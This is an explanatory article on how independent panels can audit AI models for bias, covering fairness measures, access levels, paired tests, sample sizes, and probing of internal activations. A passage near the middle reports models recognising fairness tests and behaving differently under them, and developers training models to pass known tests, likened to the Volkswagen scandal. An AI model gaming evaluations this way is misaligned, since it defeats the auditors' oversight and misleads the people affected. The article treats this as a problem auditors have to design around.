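# Independent panels that audit AI models for bias: how much access they need and what it costs

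## What bias, model parameters and audit access mean

A bias audit of an AI model is a structured check of whether the model treats some groups of people worse than others. Companies audit their own systems and sometimes pay outside firms to do it. Several proposals would instead give the job to a review panel, a body independent of the model's developer that measures bias and recommends safeguards. Some would also let the panel look at the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

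A bank might use a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to rate mortgage applicants. A loan officer enters the applicant's income, debts, credit score and address, and the model returns "approve" or "deny" with a reason. A review panel would need to find out whether applicants of different races or sexes get different answers, how big the difference is and what causes it. It would then recommend changes, such as leaving out the address, retraining the model or sending close cases to a person. Somebody else would usually have to enforce them. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) notes that audits produce information, and accountability depends on what others do with it.

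The case is a simplification. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, say in their draft paper *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models are not yet standard as standalone credit models and typically do worse than established methods on tables of figures. They think a mixed system is more plausible, in which a language model extracts information from text and a conventional model uses it. Bias could also affect lending decisions that way. In Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026), accounting advisers described AI doing mostly preparatory work on loan files, such as refreshing a credit score, although they were discussing reserves for bad loans rather than approvals.

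*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that put AI adoption at 38% of lenders in 2024, with 63% of the adopters relying on products from other companies. A bank that buys its model is only a deployer, an organisation that uses a model it may not have built, and the developer probably holds the parameters. The panel may therefore need access to both the bank and the developer.

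### What is inside the bank's model

Parameters are also called weights, because they set how much each part of the input counts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose weights are public, describes them roughly as follows. During training, a program runs the model on a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters a little after each wrong prediction. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model uses the same billions of numbers to process every applicant. None of them has a label such as "race" or "income", so the panel would learn almost nothing from a printed list. It has to run the model and observe what the numbers do.

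Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an application, and they differ from one applicant to the next. The model has a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. Tripathy and Buckmann studied activations in Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. The model approved both versions at equal rates, but the average difference between their activations grew from nothing at the start to about 1,200, in the model's own units, just before the last layer. Nobody could have found this difference by looking only at the decisions. It matters only if it can change a decision, and testing that takes further experiments.

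At the end of the stack, the model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the same study, Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every answer except A for approve and B for deny, and used the difference between the two logits as a measure of confidence. This measure could help a panel distinguish between two approved applicants, one with an approval probability of 95% and the other with 55%. A small change could turn the second approval into a denial. If most of the narrowly approved applicants belong to one group, a count of approvals will not show it.

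Training data is the material from which the model learned. For a general-purpose model, this is mostly text unrelated to lending. If the bank trained the model further on its own past decisions, however, the model could learn to repeat any disparities in how loan officers treated applicants. Agarwal and colleagues cite figures showing that, for one common class of home purchase loan, US lenders turned down 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants in 2023. Earlier research they draw on found that such differences persist after accounting for credit score, income and debt.

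### What a panel may mean by bias

The simplest measure compares decision rates. Write D = 1 when the bank approves an applicant. The demographic parity gap is then

demographic parity gap = P(D = 1 | group A) − P(D = 1 | group B)

where P(D = 1 | group A) is the share of group A that the bank approves. If the model gives scores, the gap is the difference between the average scores. A version of the measure uses a ratio, and a rule of thumb in US law treats a group's approval rate as suspect when it falls to 80% of the other group's rate or less. The panel needs only the decisions and each applicant's group to calculate either one.

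A second approach compares mistakes. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay the loan and Y = 0 for one who would not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition they named equalized odds, which requires equal error rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, group A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, group B)

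The first line means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in both groups. The second means that people who would default have the same chance of getting a loan by mistake in both groups. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only the first line. A practical problem is that the bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

A panel can also change one detail in an application and see whether the model's answer changes. Characteristics such as race and sex are protected attributes, which means that by law decisions must not depend on them. Deleting a protected attribute from the form does not rule out bias, because a model can predict it from other details, called proxies, such as a name, dialect or postcode.

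Agarwal and colleagues tested neighbourhood as a proxy for race. They gave each of 8,373 real mortgage applications to four small open models twice, once with its original neighbourhood and once with a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gaps, denied 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications with a mostly White neighbourhood. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap. The swap also changed the neighbourhood's relative income by up to 10%, so race may not explain the whole difference in denials.

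*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested newer models with a subtler cue and got a very different result. It sent hiring, lending and medical triage files to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a gap that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Neither study refutes the other, because they used different models and cues. A name hints at race, whereas the mortgage files stated the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage.

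Stereotyped associations are a looser kind of bias, because they don't have to involve a decision. A model has this bias if it links a group with certain traits, for instance by pairing pleasant words with White names and unpleasant words with Black ones. Tripathy and Buckmann cite experiments in which models that avoid openly biased answers still make such pairings. At the bank, this bias might show up in summaries that describe one applicant as "careful with money" and another with the same finances as "struggling".

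Political slant is a consistent lean towards one side in answers to contested political questions. It matters less for a loan rating than for a bank chatbot that customers can ask about, say, a rent control proposal. A panel can test for part of it by changing only the party membership mentioned in a file and checking whether the output changes. Open questions are harder to test because no repayment record shows the right answer, and the panel has to decide what it will accept as neutral.

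### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. A perfect predictor approves only the people who would repay. It makes no errors in either group, so it meets equalized odds, but it has a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points (50% against 30%). It also fails the 80% rule, because group B's approval rate is 60% of group A's.

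The bank could close the gap by approving 40 people in each group. Even if it knew exactly who would repay, it would then have to refuse 10 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 10 in group B who would default. Worse, as Hardt and colleagues point out, a bank could pass by picking its borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval percentages matched.

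Real predictors are imperfect, so it is also reasonable to demand that their scores be calibrated. A score is calibrated if it means the same thing in both groups, so that about 70% of people with a score of 70% repay, whichever group they belong to. Suppose the model gives every applicant in the example a score of either 70% or 20%. To be calibrated, it must give the high score to 60 people in group A and 20 in group B. If the bank approves only the high scorers, it lends to 42 of the 50 people in group A who would repay, but to only 14 of the 30 in group B.

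| Approval rule | Approved, A / B | Parity gap | Approved among those who would repay, A / B | Approved among those who would default, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 50 / 30 | 20 points | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| 40 from each group | 40 / 40 | 0 points | 80% / 100% | 0% / 14% |
| Calibrated score, high scorers only | 60 / 20 | 40 points | 84% / 47% | 36% / 9% |

Better engineering cannot remove this conflict entirely. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three conditions together only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate, here the share of people who would repay. The conditions are: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the predicted property, and equal average scores across groups for people who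 lack it. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof covers any method of scoring, including human judgment.

Critics of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, showed that its errors fell unequally on Black and White defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were calibrated, but both findings could be true at once.

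A panel therefore has to choose its measure before it can report a result. If the complaint is that creditworthy people in group B cannot get loans, equal opportunity fits. If the complaint is that the model reacts to race, changing only the race signal is the more direct test. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) describes a fair lending review of the company Upstart in which the monitor and the company reached an impasse over how to treat statistical uncertainty when judging whether a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy existed. Bogen advises evaluators to fix the range of acceptable results before they run a test.

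### Four levels of access

What the panel can measure also depends on what the bank and the developer let it see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that most later writers use.

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. The panel could submit thousands of invented mortgage applications and count the approvals.
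- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as output probabilities or selected activations. The panel could tell the 95% approval from the 55% one.
- White-box access opens the parameters, activations and architecture (the arrangement of the layers) in full. The panel could alter the activations that differ between Black and White names and see whether decisions change, or train the model further to see whether a hidden bias comes out.
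- Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, including training data, code, documents, logs and internal test results. The panel could check whether the bank used old loan decisions for training, and whether its staff had already found a gap.

Black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative, so each includes what the weaker forms allow. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor who has every parameter may not know what the training data contained, and one who has extensive documentation may be unable to run even one test application. Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

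Other writers define these access levels differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes training data in white-box access and counts a model's written reasoning steps as a grey-box signal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) accepts that black-box testers sometimes see those steps. It also treats the time an evaluator gets as a separate part of access. That seems sensible, since a week with the parameters may be worth less than two months of querying the model. Both papers are about safety and security risks, but their terms also work for bias audits. A panel's terms of reference should list exactly what it will receive, because "white-box" alone could lead to a dispute over whether training data is included.

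Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous audit.

### Internal reviews, hired auditors and panels

The same test can be much more or less credible depending on who runs it. In an internal review, the bank or the developer checks its own system. Its staff have the best access, know the product, and can catch a problem before it affects customers, but they work for people who want the product released. Bogen cites research finding that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations.

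A hired auditor is an outsider under contract to the company. The contract can give the auditor access to internal documents and unreleased products, but it can also limit what the auditor may ask and what the public may read. An auditor who hopes for future work may soften the findings. Terms vary a lot, as two audits of hiring software show. HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see its auditor's report. Pymetrics paid for its audit through a university research grant before the results came in, and gave up the right to edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still saw a conflict of interest in this arrangement.

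An independent panel does not take its questions from the company and can report unfavourable answers without the company's approval, although who appoints and pays the panel affects how far this holds in practice. Independence alone does not give it access to the model. Journalists and academics have done much of the most independent work so far, but they have often been able to test only the public version of a system, usually after release. A panel with a right to inspect the bank's model would have their freedom to publish, along with access that until now has mostly gone to employees and contractors.

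## Measuring bias from outputs and from records about people

Black-box access is enough for a controlled experiment, in which the panel submits invented mortgage applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name. The experiment can establish that the name caused a difference in the model's outputs, which is hard to do with records. If the bank also hands over its records, the panel can check how the model treated real applicants.

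### A paired test, step by step

Economists developed paired tests to study employers, sending out fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. A panel could do the same with loan files instead of résumés.

1. Write a template. Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real US job adverts and invented candidates for them, each with a school, a degree and past jobs. A fixed instruction told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
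2. Change only the name. Each candidate appeared twice, once with a distinctively Black name and once with a distinctively White one. Four pairs per advert made 24,024 pairs in total.
3. Collect the answers. The model judged each application separately, at temperature zero, a setting at which it always picks its most probable next word.
4. Compare the averages. The "yes" rate for White names minus the rate for Black names is the demographic parity gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, it was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.
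5. Compute the uncertainty, to see whether chance could explain the gap.

The last step depends on the pairs that got two different answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs (call this number b), and only the Black-named candidate did in 443 (call this c). The other 22,628 pairs got the same answer twice, so they add nothing to the gap:

gap = (b − c) / all pairs = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

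McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no answers, compares the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If names made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and this figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. It was 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, was 1.82 to 2.43 points.

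Related data and multiple tests can both make a result look firmer than it is. The four pairs for each advert had too much in common to be independent evidence, so Gao and colleagues resampled whole adverts when they calculated the interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a set of reading questions where ignoring such groups made the margin of error look about a third of its real size. Someone who tests 14 unbiased models at the 5% level will also get at least one false alarm about half the time. Two of the smaller race gaps that Gao and colleagues found were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

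GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in the study that favoured White names. The 13 models released from 2024 onwards had either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names. The largest of these gaps was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, which also had the largest gaps against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage test by Agarwal and colleagues. A panel therefore can't assume that a result from hiring holds for lending, or that a result for names holds for addresses.

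### How many applications the panel needs

A small test can easily miss a real gap. To plan the size, the panel picks a significance level, usually 5%, which is the risk of reporting a gap that isn't there. It also picks the power, usually 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. When the two groups consist of separate, unrelated applications, the number needed is roughly

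applications per group = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap²

where p is the approval rate, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If the model approves about half of all applications, detecting a 10-point gap takes 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 390 applications per group. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 9,800 per group. The gap is a fifth of the size, but the test has to be 25 times as large because the formula squares the gap.

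Paired tests need far fewer. Applicants differ in income, debt and credit score, and in an unpaired comparison these differences add noise that can hide the effect of the name. In a pair they are the same on both sides and cancel out. Miller gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for two versions of one application:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

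The left side is the noise in the difference. The last term, the covariance, is large when the two versions tend to get the same answer and zero when the applications are unrelated.

For yes-or-no decisions, a good approximation is

pairs = 7.84 × d / gap²

where d is the share of pairs that get two different answers. In the data from Gao and colleagues, Qwen3.5 said "yes" to 49% of candidates and gave different answers in 5.6% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,090 pairs are enough to detect a 2-point gap. That is 2,180 requests to the model, compared with 19,600 for the unpaired design. Llama-3.1-8B was less consistent, with different answers in 15.2% of pairs, and would need nearly 3,000 pairs. The panel won't know d in advance, so it makes sense to run a few hundred pairs first.

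Randomness in the model's answers adds more noise. At ordinary settings, a language model may approve an application once and deny it the next time. The panel can reduce this noise by sending each application several times and averaging the answers. In a worked example by Miller, four answers per question halve the variance. Repeats can remove at most two-thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging makes it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

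Grey-box access helps here too, because a panel that can read the probability of "approve" directly doesn't have to estimate it from repeated answers. Setting the temperature to zero also gives steadier answers, but Miller advises against doing it for that reason because it changes the behaviour under test. If the bank runs its model at a higher temperature, the panel should test it at that temperature.

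### Cues that bring out a hidden bias

Even a very large test will miss a bias that its cue doesn't trigger. Developers train their models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, so a test that labels race explicitly may find no bias even when a test with subtler cues would.

The best-known demonstration is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English. In one version of the test, the two texts had the same meaning. Without mentioning race, they asked the models to describe the writer and compared the adjectives each model linked to the two dialects. They also asked the models directly about African Americans.

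The strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive when Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans, but all negative when only the dialect hinted at the group. These negative associations were worse than any stereotype that researchers had recorded in surveys of Americans since 1933. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal cases, the models were more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death. Texts in Appalachian English or with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't fully explain it.

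*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast using tests borrowed from psychology. GPT-4 did well on existing bias benchmarks. When a question invited a stereotype but didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 gave the correct reply, that it could not tell, 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave it a list of words and told it to write either "black" or "white" after each one. In one typical reply, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

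The score for this test is the sum of the shares of words in each category that follow the stereotype, minus 1. GPT-4's reply scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the maximum, and an even split scores 0. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also had the models make small decisions about pairs of people. When GPT-4 was asked which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one, it more often suggested the secretarial job for the Black candidate.

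The implications for a bank are less clear. Bai and colleagues designed the decisions around particular stereotypes, and the model had to divide two roles between two people. A loan model normally judges applicants one at a time and can approve them all. Words like "black" and "dark" also have negative meanings unrelated to people. I am wary of treating a high word score as proof of biased lending, but it is a good reason to test lending decisions more closely.

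Both studies used models that are now old, and the evidence on later ones is mixed:

- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, still found little open stereotyping but marked hidden stereotyping in models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
- Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models now write before they answer. Reasoning cut the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.1, and the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1. It made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.
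- Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate about 2,000 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. All three rated African American English worse, and the difference generally grew when they saw both versions together.

Kondapally and colleagues also qualify the older finding about labels. When two of their models rated one tweet at a time, naming the dialect reduced the bias, much as Hofmann and colleagues would predict, but in side-by-side comparisons it often made the bias worse. Dialect bias may persist because training data contains too few examples of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

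Psychologists Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) go further, arguing in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that hidden bias often gets worse from one generation of models to the next. But three of the four studies they cite for this tested models from 2024 or earlier. In their name test, Gao and colleagues found no significant disadvantage for Black applicants in any model released from 2024 onwards, and Vohra and Ravikiran found none across their five newer models. Names may be a weak cue, so these results do not rule out a bias against dialect. If the bank's applicants write a letter or talk to a chatbot, the panel should test for bias based on their writing as well as their names.

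### How a test can mislead

Results can change with the wording of the prompt. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of hiring emails in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) lists other research in which the format of a prompt or the order of the options changed the answers. Rewording doesn't always have this effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring prompts in two ways, the ratings of Black candidates barely changed (−0.01 points) after they accounted for the Black and White names having appeared on different applications. Before that correction, the effect had appeared to be −0.32 points.

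Order mattered more in their study. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, although the study was too small to be certain that the order effect was larger. A panel can deal with both problems by using several wordings and shuffling the candidates.

A panel's verdict can also depend on which of a model's outputs it examines. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. For each version, five mostly older models estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Every model's average salary estimate was between 1% and 2.8% higher for the male versions, but the share of management roles among the suggested jobs differed only slightly by gender. An auditor who looked only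 at the jobs could have concluded that the models treated men and women almost equally.

Their realistic profiles differed in several ways at once, which makes it harder to say what caused the gap. The male and female versions had different names and pronouns, but also different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the adjectives affected the salary in every case, and the name, title and pronouns did so in only half of them.

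A name may not convey what the tester intended. Names also hint at class, education and nationality, so Keita and colleagues used hundreds of names for each group. When they asked four models to identify the group from the full profile, the models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time. The groups that matter also vary by country. *Can AI Judge You?* cites mixed findings on caste in India. One study found that models shortlisted more candidates with dominant-caste names, and another found that changing names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

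A more basic problem is that test cases may not resemble real ones. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job and company. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A test using a short template without those details might have missed this gap.

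Models can also often detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all the candidates equally, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the equal rankings are not good evidence of fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed strong and weak applications, and rotated the names so that each group got its share of both. With this design, the models called it a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time.

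Developers can exploit a predictable test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars passed emissions tests that did not reflect how they ran on the road. A developer that knows the panel's questions could train its model to answer them well and leave its other behaviour unchanged. This complicates the proposal by Marin-Llobet and colleagues for a shared set of bias tests, which is meant to make results comparable between models and over time. A panel could publish its method and some example questions, but keep the rest secret and replace them regularly.

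A test that finds no bias may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. To check the sensitivity of their own test, Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps in the medical rankings. Their analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. In lending, the smallest penalty their ranking test could reliably detect was about 0.13 places, roughly twice the effect they were looking for. A panel that reports "no bias found" should state the smallest gap it could have reliably detected.

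### Checking records of real decisions

With the bank's records, the panel no longer has to guess what real applications look like. But real applicants don't come in pairs that differ only in race, so the panel needs the larger, unpaired sample, and a gap in approvals may come from income or debt instead of race. The bank may also be reluctant to share complete records because they contain personal data.

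In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to find out how much incomplete data matters. They built one model to predict whether people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years, using records on 25,835 people, and another to predict whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance, using records on 221,702. Both were conventional statistical models, much simpler than a language model, that gave yes-or-no predictions from tables of data.

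In each case they trained the model on 70% of the records and kept 30% for the audit. They measured the gaps between racial groups with the full audit data to get a baseline range, then repeated the audit with worse data. They did this over 100 random splits of the records. They also changed the group labels to create versions with large gaps, because the gaps in both models were fairly small.

They compared three levels of access:

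| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | A similar real audit |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of correct and incorrect predictions for each group | Calculate the gaps, but little else | The Dutch human rights institute's study of a model for detecting childcare benefit fraud |
| Individual records, with the model's predictions or a way to obtain them | Calculate the gaps and look for causes | ProPublica's study of COMPAS |
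| Individual records without predictions, plus the type of model and its settings | Build a copy of the model and audit that | La Quadrature du Net's study of a French benefit fraud model |

Totals were the easiest data to share safely. Zaccour and colleagues protected them with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. A lower value of a setting called epsilon means more noise. With more than 5,000 records, the gaps stayed reliable even at an epsilon of 0.05, which is very strong protection. With 1,000 records, epsilon had to be about 0.5 or higher. The Dutch institute's totals served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings, so totals can be enough to prove a gap. However, the bank's panel could use totals to compare applicants with similar incomes only if it had asked for those figures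 in advance.

Individual records allow that comparison, but they are more sensitive to missing data. Data minimisation, the principle of sharing no more personal data than necessary, often means handing over fewer people or fewer details about each one. The table gives the average share of the auditors' estimates that still fell within the baseline range:

| Change to the data | Records with predictions | Records without predictions |
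|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the audit records | 68% | 69% |
| 1 of 18 features missing | 60% | 25% |
| 6 of 18 features missing | 26% | 24% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 37% | 26% |

An error that puts an estimate outside the range can be minor if the estimate still identifies the disadvantaged group and is about the right size. But small samples sometimes reversed the conclusion. In the parole case, the true gap was 7 points to the disadvantage of Black people, yet more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records suggested that the model disadvantaged White people, as did 25% of samples of 500. The sample-size formula helps explain why. At a decision rate near 50%, detecting a 7-point gap takes about 800 people per group, and a random 1,000 from this dataset would include only about 425 White people.

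When the auditor had to run the model on incomplete records, losing a single important feature could hide a large gap, though leaving out a few unimportant ones did little harm. If the records already contain the model's original predictions, removing other columns doesn't change the gap. The panel should therefore ask the bank for the original decisions, even if it can also query the model.

Missing values distorted the measured bias because they affected one group more than the other, as they often do in real life. They made a fair model look biased and a very biased model look somewhat less biased.

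The worst results came from synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble the real records so that no row describes a real person. Zaccour and colleagues tried four such programs. On average, fewer than 10% of the resulting estimates fell within the baseline range, and none did when the true gap was large. One program, PrivBayes, made every model look fair regardless of the true gap. A company could offer such data in good faith to protect its customers, and the panel would still reach the wrong conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues advise against using synthetic data in fairness audits.

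The third level of access, in which the auditor builds a copy of the model, worked about as well as the second when the data was complete and the audit sample was the same size. It needs many more records in total, because most of them are used to train the copy. The auditor also has to know how the original works, which may be realistic for a small credit model but hardly for a language model with billions of parameters.

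### When the records don't include race or sex

Zaccour and colleagues assumed that each record stated the person's race, but records often don't. A company may have no business reason to ask about race, or the law may restrict asking. Applicants can also decline to answer. Even if the bank has the information, it may remove it before sharing the records, citing privacy. The panel then can't calculate a gap between groups unless it works out which group each person belongs to.

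A common method in the United States is to infer race from surname and address. Census figures give the racial make-up of people with a certain surname and of each neighbourhood. The panel can combine the two with Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are White. The applicant lives in an area with 0.1% of the country's Black residents and 0.4% of its White residents. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for Black and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for White, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black falls from 60% based on surname alone to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.16), or about 27%. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, people with this surname are spread across the country in the same way as everyone else, which may not be true.

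Mistakes in these guesses usually make a gap look smaller, because each inferred group contains some people from the other. If the bank approves 70% of 500 applicants in group A and 50% of 500 in group B, the true gap is 20 points. If the panel puts a random 20% of each group in the wrong one, its inferred group A has 400 real members and 100 people from group B, and their approval rate is 66%. The rate for the inferred group B is 54%, so the panel reports a gap of 12 points.

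The mistakes are often not random, and they can then make the gap look larger. Suppose the panel guesses each person's group from their neighbourhood, and again gets 20% of each group wrong. The misplaced people from group B live in mostly group A areas, where incomes are higher, and the bank approves 70% of them but only 45% of the rest of group B. The misplaced people from group A live in mostly group B areas, and the bank approves 50% of them and 75% of the rest of group A. The true approval rates are still 70% for group A and 50% for group B, but the panel finds 74% and 46%. It therefore measures a gap of 28 points, when the true gap is 20 and the same number of random mistakes would have made it look like 12.

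A larger sample doesn't fix this, since it only makes the wrong figure more precise. Zaccour and colleagues cite research by Kallus and colleagues that found such substitutes unreliable for measuring disparities. The problem is particularly awkward in lending, where the address used to guess an applicant's race may also influence the lender's decision.

Paired tests don't require guessing anyone's race, because the panel chooses the applicant's group when it writes the application. For real records, the panel could ask a random sample of applicants to state their race voluntarily, then compare their answers with its guesses. This would show how often the guesses are wrong, and whether they are wrong more often for people the bank approved.

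## Measuring bias inside the model

With white-box access, the panel depends less on guessing which cue will trigger a bias. It can look for representations of race or sex in the model's activations, trace them through the model towards its decision, and alter them to see whether the decision changes.

### Reading an attribute with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about an application from the model's activations. To build one for race, the panel would run the model on a few thousand applications with known race cues, save the activations from one layer, and fit a logistic regression to most of them:

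P(Black | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations for one application, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The panel then tests the probe on the applications it held back. With two groups of equal size, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information is readable.

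A probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one more common among women and one more common among men. The women's style had more hedges such as "maybe" and tag questions such as "isn't it?", and the four models they tested tended to answer requests in that style with plainer text. They then added an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Yet the name had no significant effect on any feature of the text they measured, while the style still did. The comparison is imperfect because the output results for names came from GPT-4 and the probe results came from Llama.

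A model can also contain accurate information that its answers don't reflect. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, trained a probe on one component of Mistral-7B to estimate how demographic groups answer survey questions. The probe's estimates were 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model's answers.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a ladder of evidence. A probe is on the lowest rung because it shows only that certain activations correlate with race. To claim that race affects decisions, the panel has to change the activations and see whether the decisions change. Suppose a probe finds "race" at a layer where the bank's model also represents the value of the house. If house values differ between mostly Black and mostly White areas, the probe may be reading the house value,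 which the model might use in the same way for everyone.

According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), probes can also succeed for trivial reasons when two texts differ only in an obvious surface marker, as paired applications do. A probe that separates Black and White names may have learned the names and nothing about race. The panel can check this by training the probe on some names and testing it on others. Tripathy and Buckmann ran a related check on their mortgage pairs, comparing names within the same race, and concluded that ordinary differences between names could not explain the racial difference in activations.

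A failed probe doesn't prove that the attribute is absent. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* traces failures to a weak signal, too few examples, or activations arranged along a curve that a linear classifier captures poorly. More flexible probes did not solve the problem.

### Internal scores and bias in use

Before chatbots, researchers measured internal bias mostly in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) checks, for example, whether career words are closer to men's names and family words closer to women's. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2020) compared WEAT scores with the gaps between groups in systems that used the embeddings. Higher scores went with larger gaps only in a few narrow settings, and in many cases there was no correlation or a negative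 one. The paper advised researchers to test the applications instead.

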